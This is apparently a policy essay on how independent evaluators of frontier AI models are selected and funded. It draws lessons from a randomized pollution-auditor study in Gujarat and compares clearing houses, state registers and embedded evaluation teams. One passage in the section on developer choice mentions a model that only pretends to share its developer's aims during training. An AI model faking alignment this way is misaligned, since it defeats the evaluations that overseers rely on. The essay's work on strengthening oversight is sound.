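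Even with only one evaluator available, a developer can influence the report by limiting what the evaluator sees. A strict evaluator with access to one training run will miss whatever happened in the others. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI chose four good assessors but still finds the arrangement well short of Altman's promise. In the arrangements made so far, limits on access therefore look like a bigger problem than the choice of evaluator.

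Evaluators that depend on a developer for work have a reason to soften their findings about it. Suppose an evaluator has a $5 million contract, and a critical report would reduce its chance of renewal by 40 percentage points. Reporting honestly would then cost it $2 million on average. If someone re-checks a fifth of its reports and always notices softened findings, the deterrence formula for false claims implies that an evaluator caught softening must lose the $2 million and at least another $8 million. A small organisation might not have that much to lose, but losing its reputation could be a sufficient penalty.

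METR avoids the most direct form of this pressure. It says it accepts no funding from AI companies or their executives, according to *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, an AFP report in The Straits Times. Critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser, still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR also depends on developers for access, which they can decline to renew.

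Faculty's position is different because Anthropic pays for its work directly. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not depend financially on the company they evaluate. A large consulting company depends less on any one client than a small nonprofit does. But Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, so it may have other commercial reasons to stay on good terms with developers. More than 100 researchers signed a letter in September saying evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they examine and should accept no payment that depends on their findings.

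Suppose an institute has one testing team, each test takes 30 days, and three developers finish their models on the same day. If they wait for their results, they can release on days 30, 60 and 90. If the institute tested models in order of arrival, a developer would benefit from submitting its model before it was finished, and testers might then spend their month on a version that nobody will use. The institute can reduce this problem by requiring a working model and sending the developer to the back of the queue if it changes the model substantially.

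Evaluators also learn secrets that rivals want. Reuters reported that the companies were discussing whether to have their own employees observe the embedded teams, and whether to bar evaluators from working at more than one laboratory at a time. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic withholds its model architecture partly because evaluators may also work for other companies. METR keeps the embedded team's work separate from that of colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

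Such separation uses up scarce staff. METR has fewer than 50 full-time employees, according to CNBC. If each of five developers needed its own team of six, METR would need 30 people, well over half of its staff. Its fundraising has grown from $13.6 million in contributions in 2024 to about $71 million in commitments over six months of 2026, but even with more money, it takes time to hire or train people who know how to examine the newest models.

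### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best field evidence on choosing and paying auditors comes from *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013), a two-year study conducted with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there with a high potential to pollute had to submit annual audits, but they chose and paid their own auditors.

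The researchers randomly divided 473 factories into two groups. Factories in the control group continued to hire their own auditors. For the 233 in the treatment group, the researchers changed several things at once:

- They assigned auditors to factories at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a fixed rate that was higher than the usual price of an audit.
- They sent staff from engineering colleges to repeat about a fifth of the auditors' measurements, usually soon after the audit.
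- In the second year, they also paid auditors more if their readings were closer to the repeated measurements.

The researchers also had some measurements repeated in the control group, which still used the old system. Auditors there reported that only 7 percent of factories exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but the repeat measurements showed that 59 percent did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. A reading slightly below the limit was enough to pass, so an auditor who wanted to please a client had no reason to report a much lower one.

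Under the new system, auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Some auditors worked in both groups during the same year, and they reported more truthfully about the factories to which the researchers had assigned them. The improvement therefore came at least partly from changing who hired the auditors and how they were paid, not just from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

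Factories in the treatment group also reduced their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average compared with the control group, and the heaviest polluters accounted for most of the reduction. The regulator tended to reserve its harshest penalties for extreme violations, so these factories had the most to fear from an accurate report.

### What carries over to AI

The experiment is strong evidence that a client who chooses and pays its auditor can corrupt the audit, and that different rules can largely fix the problem. It is weaker evidence for any single rule, because all the treatment factories received all the new rules together. The experiment can't show how well random assignment would have worked without repeated measurements, or how much the higher pay contributed. A clearing house for AI that copied only random assignment would be relying on a rule that nobody has tested alone.

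The larger difficulty is measurement. Gujarat's auditors used standard methods to measure known substances with legal limits, and a second team could repeat the measurements at the same chimney a few days later. Embedded evaluators, by contrast, decide which training records to read and which experiments to run, so two honest teams may reach different conclusions. After the Hugging Face attack, Mother Jones reports, a team of three researchers had six days on site at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the material. A second team could not have repeated that investigation just by repeating a measurement. The researchers themselves warned that the agents had much worse judgement than people.

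An operator could still re-check part of the work. If the evaluator records its exact tests and stores the version of the model it examined, a second team could repeat a random fifth of those tests. The second team would need the same security clearance and some of the same computing power. It could expose invented or badly run tests, but it would not notice if the first team had left out a test it should have run.

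Gujarat also had many factories, a pool of auditors and a regulator that could close a factory or cut off its electricity. In AI, a few developers share a few evaluators. If only one group has the skill to assess biological risks, biosecurity evaluators can't be assigned at random. An alarming report also has less effect if nobody can order the developer to act on it, though it may still lead to lawsuits, lost customers or political pressure.

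### A clearing house, state registers and embedded teams

The most direct attempt to apply similar principles to AI is the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (September 2026). It proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, assign them neutrally to audits and collect fees from developers that choose to join. The government would oversee the auditing companies. The Federation compares this arrangement with audits of public companies, whose auditors need accreditation from an independent board under government oversight.

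Several governments have instead concentrated on who may act as an evaluator. In September 2026, California's governor signed two laws, one creating a framework for independent verification organisations and the other a state register of AI auditors. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress in July, contains a similar provision. The idea comes from the policy nonprofit Fathom, which proposed in 2025 that the government license these organisations to test whether developers meet safety criteria. Fathom calls this a marketplace, which suggests that developers would choose a licensed evaluator and pay for its work. Its chief executive told CNBC that government oversight is needed because evaluators that depend on large laboratories for revenue might otherwise "start rubber-stamping stuff".

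The table compares these designs with testing by US agencies.

| Design | Who assigns | Who pays | What becomes public | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | The developer | The developer, or the evaluator's donors | Findings, with redactions and sometimes only with the developer's approval | Some of the developer's factual claims, but no assignment rule |
| Clearing house | The clearing house | Developers, through fees | The accreditation standards, and ideally the assignment rule | Whether the operator followed its rule, if it holds the draw in public |
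| State licences and registers | Probably the developer | Probably the developer | The list of approved evaluators | Whether the evaluator is qualified, but not why the developer chose it |
| US government testing | Federal agencies | Taxpayers | Some results, but not classified thresholds or scores | Very little without a security clearance |

If a clearing house assigns evaluators by simple lottery, developers don't state a preference among evaluators, so they can't misreport one. The clearing house would still need to ask what kind of model each developer has built, because a biology specialist shouldn't be testing for cyberattacks. A developer could slant its description to get an easier group of evaluators. An embedded evaluator or a short preliminary test could check the description.

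The assumption that participants are separate and have no other interests is harder to satisfy. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before Goodfire became one of its assessors, and that Goodfire declined. A clearing house could exclude evaluators that have such ties to a developer, but developers could exploit this rule. A developer that fears a strict evaluator could offer it a small consulting contract, then declare a conflict of interest to remove it from the draw. To prevent this, the clearing house could ignore contracts signed after a developer joins when it decides whom to exclude, and require evaluators on its list to refuse new ones.

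Outsiders could easily check that the clearing house followed its announced rule if it published the list of eligible evaluators and held a public lottery, using a method that prevents anyone from steering the result. The remaining weakness is that joining is voluntary. If developers can withdraw after seeing the draw, they will accept lenient evaluators and reject strict ones. They would therefore have to commit before the draw, and the clearing house would have to announce every withdrawal. Developers that never joined would still face only public suspicion.

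Embedded evaluators are best able to meet the remaining condition, that the facts are true. A team inside a company can see whether a supposedly finished model is still in training, or whether the version under test is the one the company uses. A clearing house can't see either of these things, and a register reveals even less. Congress could combine embedded teams with a clearing house that assigns them and sets the minimum access every developer must give them. Without that minimum, a developer could accept a randomly chosen evaluator and then show it very little.

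The money could also come from pooled or government funding, which Anthropic says it would prefer in the long term. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a pooled fund with an independent manager, which would also reduce antitrust concerns about competitors paying for something together. The fund would set eligibility criteria for evaluators, such as a record of finding flaws in models and strong internal security. It resembles Gujarat's central pool, but it would have to fix each evaluator's fee before the work began and keep developers from influencing the next grant.

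The European Union addresses a smaller part of the cost. Under its code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers of models with systemic risks should give external evaluators free access for testing, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). Free access saves evaluators the price of running the model but doesn't pay their salaries.

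### The case for letting developers choose

Developers have some good reasons to want to choose their evaluators. Few organisations can examine the newest models competently, and a developer may know better than a government office which ones understand its systems. Anthropic says an evaluator has to know how evaluations go wrong, for example when a model only pretends to share its developer's aims during training. A lottery could assign a team that would miss this.

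Security matters at least as much. An embedded evaluator may see training methods worth billions of dollars to a rival, or dangerous capabilities that criminals could use. A developer that has worked with an evaluator for years has some evidence that the evaluator keeps secrets. The developer would probably give a randomly assigned team less access, and the public might then learn less from that independent team than from a familiar evaluator that can see almost everything.

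Developers can also act quickly. Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture six days after Amodei's pledge and had METR working inside the company within five weeks. A federal clearing house would first need legislation, staff and an accreditation procedure, and several generations of models might appear in the meantime.

A developer's choice of evaluator can be informative, but only if outsiders know which evaluators are strict. A developer with a safe model will then choose a strict one to show that the model is safe, and a developer that chooses a lenient one will look as if it has something to hide. In Gujarat, outsiders could not tell strict auditors from lenient ones by the audits alone, because a false reading just below the limit looked much like a true one. The first embedded reports on AI developers are too few to show which evaluators are strict.

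As a compromise, the clearing house could name three evaluators at random, let the developer reject one, and draw one of the other two at random. This would protect a developer from a team it has good reason to distrust, but it would also let developers avoid strict evaluators more often. Suppose half of all evaluators are strict, and developers always reject a strict one when they can. The chance of getting a strict evaluator would then fall from one half under an ordinary lottery to 5 in 16, or about 31 percent. The clearing house could require a reason for each rejection and publish how often each evaluator was rejected. The evaluators that developers regularly avoid might well be the ones the public should trust most.
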